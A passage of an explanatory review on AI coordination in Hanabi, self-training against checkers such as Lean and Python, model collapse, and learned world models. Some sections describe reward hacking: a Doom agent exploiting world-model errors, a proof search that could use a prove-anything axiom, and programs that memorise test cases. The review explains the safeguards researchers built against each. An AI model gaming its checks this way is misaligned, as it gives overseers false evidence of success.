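Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five coloured stacks in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. They can give only a limited number of hints, and experienced groups attach extra meanings to them. A hint about a card's colour may mean "play this card now" in one group and "keep it" in another.

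Ataraxos averages 24.65 points in two-player Hanabi when it plays with a copy of itself, and it gets a perfect score in 78% of games. More computing could improve that result by almost nothing, and the result is little evidence of how well Ataraxos would play with strangers. Earlier experiments, which the 2022 Diplomacy study cites, found that Hanabi agents trained by plain self-play did poorly with people or with human-like partners.

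*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the piKL idea to Hanabi and, in two large experiments with human players, compared the resulting agent with one trained to be the best possible partner for a simple imitation of people. Both agents used human data, so the experiments compare ways of using it rather than test whether it helps. The piKL agent did better. One plausible reason is that an agent trained with a flawed imitation learns to rely on the imitation's flaws. The study also found that human experts did surprisingly badly when paired with a varied group of strangers, so people are not a perfect standard for this kind of teamwork. The method's main limitation is that it needs many human games.

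In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) invite researchers to find out how few human games are enough to train an agent to play with people. They trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of games and host them on a server where other researchers can test their agents. They published only 3,079 games for those researchers to learn from. The stand-ins make tests easy to run and repeat, but a good score with them is evidence of how well an agent would play with people only to the extent that the stand-ins play as people do.

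### Simulated partners

Some researchers try to do without human data by training an agent with many different artificial partners, in the hope that human behavior will fall within their range. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) did this in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. A second program searched for partners with whom the agent did badly, and a generative model kept those partners from becoming senseless or obstructive. The agent then did better than agents trained by earlier methods, both in simulation and with real people. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), 20 people played with agents on five layouts, and the new method beat the others on all but the hardest. These tasks are small and simple, with few possible conventions. According to the 2022 Diplomacy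 study, methods without human data had not yet been competitive with people in large cooperative games.

Language models can also serve as artificial partners. They learn from a great deal of human writing, so they draw on observations of people that a game's rules don't contain. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for delegating coordination work to an AI agent, uses language models to play the people who would answer the agent's messages. Users can then see how the agent handles awkward cases before it contacts anyone. The simulated replies only have to be plausible for this purpose.

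A training partner has to be more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is discouraging. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) reviews an evaluation that found nine language models generally failed to behave like people, especially after training on human feedback. Even models that matched people well in some respects changed their behaviour after small alterations that made no substantial difference to human answers. Another study it reviews simulated pairs of personalities and reported 88% accuracy for several models working together, against 50% for a single model, but that task differs from cooperating with someone in a game.

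This oversensitivity is a particular problem in training, because a policy can learn to trigger reactions that no real person would have. Simulated road users raise the same concern for self-driving cars. The 2025 paper addressed the oversensitivity by adjusting its language models with data from real people.

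## Experiments with mathematics, code and synthetic data

A program can learn from games against itself because the rules score every game correctly. Parts of mathematics and programming similarly have a *checker*, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. A proof assistant can check each step of a proof, and a computer can run code to see what it outputs. Most writing has no checker. For example, no program can reliably tell whether a paragraph about medieval churches is true, so a language model trained on another model's paragraphs also learns that model's mistakes.

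### A proof assistant as a rule book

Lean is a proof assistant. A user gives it a mathematical statement in a formal language and then builds the proof by typing commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays what the user may assume and which goals remain. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the user first assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". Another tactic splits this into two goals, Q and P, and both follow from the assumption. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole proof.

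Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, turned this process into a single-player game. The state is the list of assumptions and goals, an action is a tactic, and Lean computes the next state. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score and the game ends when no goals remain, so the shortest proof scores highest.

Unlike chess, theorem proving in Lean has no list of legal moves, because a tactic can be any piece of text. The network has to propose tactics, and Lean discards those that fail. The prover also never has to commit to a move, so it can keep one search tree for the whole attempt and go back to any earlier state.

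Lean gives the next state and the score as exactly as the rules of chess do, and there is no opponent to model, but it does not supply a starting position. Self-play in chess can begin every game from the same arrangement of pieces, whereas a proof begins from a statement that a person or program has to choose.

Once the statement is fixed, finding a proof is a matter of computing, because a proof uses nothing but the axioms and the rules of logic. (The usual axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, and no amount of computing from those axioms will settle them.)

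### Random theorems in geometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems about points, lines and circles in the plane. Very few human proofs in this field exist in a form that a computer can check, so a network had little to imitate. Trinh, Wu and colleagues instead generated statements at random.

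The generator built by Trinh and colleagues starts with a random figure. A symbolic engine, which combines a fixed list of geometric rules with some algebra, deduces every fact it can about the figure. The generator then traces each fact back to the parts of the figure used in its proof. Trinh and colleagues ran it on nearly a billion figures and kept more than 100 million different theorems with their proofs.

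Tracing back also produces examples of adding a new point, a step that the engine cannot do. Hard problems often need an extra point that is not in the problem statement. For example, to show that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, a solver can add D, the midpoint of BC, and compare the triangles ABD and ACD, whose sides match. If a random figure happens to include D, the engine can prove that the angles are equal, and the trace shows that the proof relied on D even though the conclusion involves only A, B and C. The generator then moves D from the problem into the proof, so the network can learn from an example of adding a useful point. About 9% of the synthetic proofs contained such a step.

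A language model was trained first on all the proofs and then on that 9%. To solve a new problem, the engine deduces what it can. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point and the engine tries again.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
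|---|---|
| Wu's method (algebra) | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method turns geometry into equations, and its rules are in theory enough to decide all 30 test problems, but Trinh and colleagues limited it to 48 hours on each. None of the 30 problems were among the 100 million synthetic theorems, so AlphaGeometry was not simply reproducing memorized answers. It still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, and also 21 in a separate test with less than 2% of the search.

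People wrote the engine's rules, and those rules already implied every theorem in the training data. Generating the theorems put that knowledge in a form a network could use to learn where to put a point, which it could not have worked out from the rules alone.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, increased the share of 2000–2024 IMO geometry problems solved from 54% to 84%. They used a better language model, more synthetic data and an engine that took 3.4 seconds on a test where the old one took almost 20 minutes. They also extended the formal language so that it could express 88% of the problems, up from 66%. The remaining 12% involve things like inequalities and solid geometry, and faster computers would not help with those until someone extends the language again.

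### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, built by Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean and covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by learning from existing data. Its network was trained first on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's public library.

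To supply starting positions, a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made many translations of each, around 80 million statements in all. During training, a scheduler picked a statement and randomly assigned the program to prove or disprove it. The scheduler favoured new statements and those the program solved on some attempts but not others, and it allowed more search after each failure. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted became training examples.

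Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main training, which took about 80,000.

AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this method and ordinary search on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates.

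| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setting in the last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the one in the first and solves 25 to 28 percentage points more of the problems. Hubert and colleagues kept Lean code out of the general text and removed training problems that resembled the test problems. That text may still have included some solutions in ordinary language, which could have helped a little.

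At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof trained on variants of each problem it solved for two or three days, far longer than contestants get.

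Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest. Only one of the 500 candidates had to be correct, because a proof would identify it.

### A model that sets its own coding tasks

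A programming language can also serve as a checker. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model invent coding tasks and solve them, with the Python interpreter supplying the right answers. Each task has a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output.

The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the others. Suppose the program returns the largest number in a list, the input is [3, 1, 2] and the output is 3. The model may have to predict the 3, find an input that produces 3, or write a program that matches several examples of inputs and outputs. Many inputs produce 3, so Python checks a proposed input by running the program on it instead of comparing it with the original.

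The model earns a reward for solving a task and another for setting a good one. The reward for setting a task is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the model's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if all or none succeed. If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75. The formula favours tasks that the model can only just solve, and these become harder as it improves. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

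Zhao and colleagues' method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 on nine tests of coding and mathematics. The best comparison model of the same size, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. That 1.8-point lead is small, since two of the tests are contests of 30 questions, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. Several models trained on human mathematics problems also did better on the mathematics tests. A different model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.5 after training on human problems and 19.2 with the new method.

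The ten-point gain over the starting model is more convincing because it appeared on skills the model was not directly trained on. The average for mathematics rose by 15 points, although every training task was about code. Larger models gained more, with a rise of 5.7 points at three billion weights and 13.2 at fourteen billion.

"Zero data" in the paper's title means that nobody supplied any tasks. The starting models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code, and without it they would hardly ever have produced a valid program. Training the model to set tasks contributed only a small part of the improvement. In a test with a related starting model, the average rose from 39.8 to 45.4 when the model was rewarded only for solving tasks, and to 46.8 with the full method.

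### Research mathematics in 2026

All of these systems worked on contest problems or small exercises. In February 2026, First Proof gave AI developers a week to try ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

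In August OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as solutions or substantial progress. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the results came with Lean proofs with no unfinished steps. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. By that account, Lean did the job of an expert reviewer after the arguments were found, whereas in AlphaProof it steered the search.

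Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances in mathematics too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the set saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

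On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. A mathematician who wants to build on one of those has to check it by reading the proof. Few people have the expertise to check any particular one, and reading proofs may now take longer than producing them.

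### What a checker does not supply

A program that learned only to produce correct proofs could produce endless useless ones, since Lean would accept a million variations on 2 + 2 = 4. The training schemes above avoid this by choosing problems of the right difficulty, which makes for good practice but is unrelated to whether the answers matter. AlphaGeometry's random figures mostly lack the symmetry that people like in a theorem. Hubert and colleagues say that research also requires new concepts, whereas contest problems use a fixed stock of them, and that how to give AI mathematical taste is still an open question. The ten problems that OpenAI chose in August were already considered important because mathematicians had been trying to solve them.

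Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, 0 − 1 equals 0. A person who writes "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" may be thinking only of numbers from 1 upwards, but in Lean the statement is false at n = 0. The opposite mistake is to write assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in miniF2F, a widely used set of test problems, and corrected them before using it.

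AlphaProof's translator produced a correct formal statement on the first attempt for 60% of a sample of IMO problems. Its success rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. AlphaProof also did worse in combinatorics, solving 20% of the problems compared with 73% in algebra. Bad translations may have left it with too little useful practice in combinatorics, or combinatorics may be harder to translate and to prove. Even the human experts failed to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on their first day.

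A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because the program can still try to prove or disprove it, but a mistranslation matters a great deal when someone announces a theorem. The reader of a Lean proof can skip the proof but has to read the statement and every definition it uses. Problems that people write can also be wrong. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

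Tests try only a few of a program's possible inputs, so the program can pass them without doing what it should, whereas a proof covers every case. A model that has to match the examples 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 could write a program that just stores those two answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore show the model only half of the examples and test its program on all of them. Their check that a program always gives the same output is weaker. They run the program twice, so one that returns the result of a coin toss would pass half the time.

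Lean needed similar precautions. While AlphaProof works on one goal, its software temporarily closes the others with a placeholder axiom that can prove anything. If AlphaProof learned to use this axiom, it would appear to solve every problem. Hubert and colleagues hide the axiom from the program and separately recheck each finished proof to confirm that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

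A test that accepts some wrong answers does more harm as problems get harder. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, 71% of the answers that pass are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time on harder problems, about 9% of the answers that pass are correct, so a model trained on them would learn mostly from wrong answers.

### Fitting a curve to its own samples

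In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output and nothing checks that output. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output has little in common with the original data, a result they call *model collapse*. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* explains that the drift is gradual and the tools would not suddenly stop working.

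The effect appears with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose someone measures the heights of ten people, calculates the mean and variance, and discards the measurements. She then draws ten imaginary heights from the bell curve with that mean and variance, fits a new curve to them, and repeats. If the true heights have a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation typically falls to about 5 after 12 rounds and to about 0.6 after 50. By then the imaginary heights are nearly identical, and they may be several centimetres from 170.

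This happens because the errors multiply, even though the usual formula for the variance is unbiased, meaning correct on average. If each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, its average over many runs stays the same, but one round of each leaves it at 0.75 of its old value. Most runs therefore shrink towards zero, while a few with enormous variances keep the average up.

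Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Larger samples only slow this down. With 1,000 heights per round, the standard deviation takes about 1,400 rounds to halve.

Categories also disappear when each model is fitted to samples from the previous one. If one person in 1,000 has a certain blood type, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one with it. A model fitted to that sample gives the blood type a probability of zero, so it can't reappear in later generations. Eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

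For a test on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. The models trained on generated text were 20 to 28 points worse, though still much better than the original OPT-125m. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

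This experiment is a harsh test in some ways. The model is tiny by current standards, and each generation's text entirely replaced the previous generation's. The generation method looked for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which removes unusual text even from a perfect model's output.

### Keeping the real data

When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, performance got only slightly worse. The height example shows why. Suppose for simplicity that the standard deviation σ is known and only the mean is estimated, from n values per round. Each round adds a new random error with variance σ²/n. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the total error after k rounds has variance kσ²/n.

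If a tenth of each sample consists of new real heights, each round keeps only nine-tenths of the previous error, and the variance of the estimate levels off at σ²/n divided by 1 − 0.9², or about 5.3σ²/n. After 1,000 rounds the estimate is about as good as after 20.

Accumulating data works better still. Suppose she keeps the original heights and every synthetic batch, and fits each new curve to the whole pile. By round k the new batch is only one part in k of the pile, so its error counts for 1/k as much, and the variance after k rounds is

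(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the standard error is at most 28% larger than with the real heights alone, however many rounds go by. Shumailov's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that each generation is trained only on the output of the last one. Text on the internet lies between these cases, since old human writing mostly stays there, but model output may grow faster than other writing.

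But avoiding collapse is a modest achievement, because in both calculations the estimate is worse than if she had ignored the synthetic heights and used only the ten real ones.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review of work on models that improve themselves, is more pessimistic. It describes collapse as persisting in larger models and appearing even with very small fractions of synthetic data. This can be consistent with the calculations, depending on what counts as collapse. If 1% of the data comes from a source whose heights are 10 centimetres too low, the average ends up a millimetre too low, and adding more data in the same proportions neither corrects the error nor increases it.

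### What selection adds

Real data can also enter through the choice of which generated examples to keep. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 20% of the time and writes 1,000 solutions. Training on all of them would leave its success rate at about 20%. If a checker picks out the 200 correct solutions and the model trains on those, it becomes more likely to produce correct ones. For someone who knew only that 20% were right, each verdict removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average.

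The source of those bits depends on the checker. Lean's verdicts follow from the axioms, so they add no information in Shannon's sense, in line with the data processing inequality, but they make existing information usable. If a chemist tests each proposed recipe in the laboratory, every verdict is an observation, and the selected examples contain facts about the world that the model could not have computed.

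A model that judges its own work has no outside check. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that self-criticism usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct a mistake even when told where it is. Self-criticism can also strengthen a wrong belief.

### Synthetic data without a checker

Unchecked synthetic data can still be useful if its source contains information the learner lacks. In *distillation*, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student never trained on most of the teacher's data, so the outputs contain much information that is new to it. They can also be more informative than ordinary examples. A person might label a photograph "wolf", but a teacher's output of 70% wolf, 29% husky and 1% cat also shows which animals look alike.

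The student model generally learns the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge, but a single round of distillation doesn't lead to collapse because the process stops there. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to learn from. A model can also learn from its own predictions on new inputs, as AlphaFold did with protein structures, but the benefit then depends on keeping the more reliable predictions.

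Unchecked data can help produce checked data, as it did for AlphaProof's translator. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean but wrote out their reasoning for only about 50. Hubert and colleagues had Gemini write reasoning for the others in the style of those 50, which gave them about 7,000 examples. They removed only examples that broke simple formatting rules and did not check whether the reasoning was sound. After training on these examples, the translator produced new translations of problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove that each new version was equivalent to the expert one. Keeping only the translations it proved equivalent brought the total to about 70,000 examples.

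*Augmentation* makes new examples by changing old ones in ways that should not affect the answer. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on rotated and reflected Go positions. These added only the information that the board is symmetrical, which the programmers knew and the network would otherwise have had to learn. Similarly, a mirrored photograph of a cat can keep the label "cat".

The method fails when the programmers are wrong about which changes preserve an example's meaning. A mirrored "b" becomes a "d", and if a chess position is turned upside down while the pieces keep their colours, the pawns move the wrong way.

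## Experiments with learned world models

Chess programs, proof assistants and Python interpreters return the true next state because people wrote the rules that define it. For most other activities nobody has written such rules, but a program can learn a substitute, called a world model, from records of what happened after each action. Computers can then run the model as often as needed. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, explains that this would help most where real trials are slow. Training a single machine-learning model can take days and validating a scientific result can take months, so an agent that learned either job by trial and error would get very few trials.

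Experiments with world models measure how much good behaviour a program gets out of a given amount of real experience.

### Encoding, predicting and imagining

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its surroundings while acting in them. Suppose it is playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials from a landscape of blocks and make tools from them. At each step t, an encoder network compresses the screen image into a short code z_t. A second network keeps a running memory h_t, which it updates from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action:

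h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

A predictor predicts z_t from h_t alone, without the new image. Other networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward and whether the game continues, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the image.

The program trains these networks on recorded sequences, adjusting them to reconstruct the images, predict the rewards, and bring the code predicted from memory closer to the code computed from the real image. Once the predicted codes are good, the program can use them in place of real images and run forward without the game. A rollout is then just a series of short codes, which takes little computation because the program doesn't have to draw the imagined screens.

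A program can use a learned world model to *plan*, as MuZero does, by trying out several courses of action in the model before each decision and taking the one that looks best. It can also *practise* in the model, as the Dreamer programs do, by running its policy there during training and reinforcing the actions that earned more reward.

### MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules inside it with networks:

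s⁰ = h(o), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The network h turns the observed position o into an internal state, a block of numbers. The network g takes an internal state and a candidate move, and outputs the next internal state and a reward. The network f outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To train them, the program takes a position from a finished game and feeds in the next five moves that the players really made. It then adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the real rewards, the result of the game and the choices of the search. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero never has to redraw anything. Its internal state can leave out whatever doesn't affect those three predictions, and need not resemble a board. (As Jiang showed, training a model only on such quantities can select a false one when the system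 is random, but chess, shogi and Go involve no chance.)

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It did this without being given the legal moves or the end of the game inside its search, so it had learned enough of the rules to plan with. But it still played its training games on a simulator that applied the true rules. In board games, the learned model therefore replaced the rules in the search but did not reduce the experience needed for training.

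MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years of continuous play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze used a hundredth as many frames. It searches old positions again with its newest networks, which gives it better training targets without any new play. This substitutes computing for observation, though the variant played less well.

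### Atari in two hours

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published in 2021, cut the amount of play needed to 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours. MuZero's networks learn only from rewards, values and moves, and two hours of play contain few rewards. EfficientZero therefore also trains the model to predict an internal state after each action that resembles the one computed from the real next image. This lets the model learn from every frame, including those without rewards. When Ye and colleagues removed this training objective, the average score fell by more than half.

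They also made two smaller changes. The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps, because the exact frame in which a reward arrives is hard to foresee and rarely matters. The program also runs fresh searches to recompute the values attached to old records, because those records came from a weaker policy.

Atari scores usually come as a percentage of a human tester's, with random play as 0%. The tester had practised for about two hours.

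| Program | Frames per game | Continuous play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 731% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 2 hours | about 110% |

The last row covers 26 games and the others 57, so the medians are only roughly comparable. Given the same two hours, MuZero averaged about 56% of the human score and EfficientZero roughly 190%. The comparison with other methods is also flawed because, as Hafner and colleagues point out, EfficientZero restarts levels early and so gets more varied data than the other methods do.

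### DreamerV3 practises in imagination

DreamerV3 has a policy network, called the actor, which picks each action directly from h_t and z_t without searching. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward. Both learn from imagined rollouts, which start from a moment in the recorded play and continue for 16 steps. The actor chooses the actions, the world model predicts their consequences, and the critic estimates the reward after the last step. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.

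Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a hard test because the player has to find or make a sequence of 12 items in a landscape that is different every time. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues guided the program only with rewards for reaching items in the sequence. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. Several strong competing methods got as far as the iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, but none found a diamond.

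DreamerV3's Minecraft result counts agents that found a diamond at least once, so it doesn't show how often they succeed. Hafner and colleagues also simplified block breaking, because a policy that acts partly at random has trouble holding a key down for long enough. An earlier program, OpenAI's VPT, had found diamonds by learning from human play and then practising in the game, using 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 used one GPU for nine days and no human play.

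In separate tests on two tasks, Hafner and colleagues varied the size of the networks from 12 million to 400 million weights. Larger networks scored higher and needed less interaction with the game, as did programs that made more training updates for each real step. At least on these tasks, a program with more computing could thus learn from less experience.

In tests, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct images, which MuZero doesn't do, and much less on learning to predict rewards and values. Images are plentiful and rewards are rare, so a model that has to reconstruct every image has far more to learn from. This is probably also why EfficientZero gained so much from learning to predict its next internal state.

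### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error can break things, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore tried to train a program, Dreamer 4, to get diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. Dreamer 4 did not play the game until the final test. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included the video, every mouse movement and key press, and a log of events such as obtaining an item.

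In the first of three training phases, the world model learned to predict the video from the actions. In the second, the program added a policy that imitated the contractors and a network that predicted rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. In the third, the policy practised inside the frozen world model.

Hafner and colleagues then ran each agent for 1,000 one-hour episodes in new landscapes.

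- **VPT**, in the version that had learned only by imitation, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further. It had trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about 100 times as much play as Dreamer 4 used.
- **A policy built on Gemma 3**, a general model for text and images, imitated the same contractors and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.
- **Dreamer 4** made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, an iron one in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%.

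Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes is a small number, compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.4%, but Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game. The iron pickaxe results are stronger evidence, and Hafner and colleagues report that practice in imagination improved on imitation most at the hardest steps. However, part of Dreamer 4's lead over VPT came from a fixed list of intermediate tasks that guided it towards the diamond, which VPT did not have.

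Dreamer 4 learned from more hours of play than DreamerV3 did, but it replaced the agent's own trial and error with recordings of people who already knew how to play. Unlike DreamerV3, it also had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Most of the recorded actions turned out to be unnecessary. In one test, Hafner and colleagues gave the model all the video but the actions for only 100 hours of it. The model got 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of how closely predicted images match real ones, and the full benefit on another. The researchers also withheld the actions for two regions of the game that look nothing like the rest, so the model saw those regions only in unlabelled video. It still got 76% to 80% of the benefit there. This matters for training models of the ordinary world, because video without recorded actions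 is far more common than video with them.

People tested Dreamer 4 directly by trying to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis and none in Lucid, both earlier Minecraft models. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built often appeared after a player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into something else.

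### A policy that learned the model's mistakes

A program that learns inside a world model will tend to exploit any error in the model that raises its score. Ha and Schmidhuber found a clear case in 2018, when they trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a level of the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. One network learned to compress the images and another to predict what came next, both from 10,000 episodes of random play. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside the predictions.

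In some versions of the model, the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, and others that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. These movements did not work in Doom. Finding such movements is called *model exploitation*, and the earlier bounds on model error allow for it.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. A trick that relies on a precise response from the model fails when that response varies.

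| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The temperature sets how random the learned model's predictions are. At the lowest temperature, the agent had an almost perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in the real Doom than random movement, which scores 210. At 1.15, it did better in Doom than in the model, apparently because the model had become harder than the game. At higher temperatures, the predictions were so random that the agent could learn less from them.

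Agents scored highest in the model at the temperatures where they did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not use those scores to choose a temperature. They had to run the agents in the real game to settle on 1.15, which means that correcting the model's flaw required some real observations.

### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reduced the damage from model errors by limiting how long the policy could stay inside the model. Each imagined rollout starts from a state in the real records and runs for one to 25 steps, depending on the task. If a robot has taken 1,000 real steps, a five-step rollout from each state it passed through gives 5,000 imagined steps, each at most five predictions away from a recorded state. A single 5,000-step rollout would give the same number of steps, but errors would accumulate over nearly all of it.

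They also trained several networks on the same data and picked one at random for each prediction. The networks tend to agree where there is enough data and to make different mistakes elsewhere, so behavior that exploits one network's mistakes often fails on another. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method that used no model did after 3 million.

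A short rollout doesn't reach distant consequences, so a learned value estimate, the critic, has to stand in for them. In DreamerV3, with γ = 0.997, the 16 imagined steps carry under 5% of the total weight that discounting gives to the future. The critic supplies the rest, and it learns mostly from imagined rollouts. In Minecraft, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds. DreamerV3 can still obtain diamonds because the critic learns the value of having, say, an iron pickaxe, and training gradually passes that value back to earlier states. Errors in the critic can spread in the same way.

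Dreamer 4 adds two further precautions. Training penalizes the policy for departing from a frozen copy of the one that imitated the contractors, much as it penalized the Diplomacy agents for departing from human play. The policy also learned from a sample weighted toward recordings in which the player succeeded at one of the tasks, but the world model learned to predict only from a uniform sample, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often.

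### Training the model to be a good teacher

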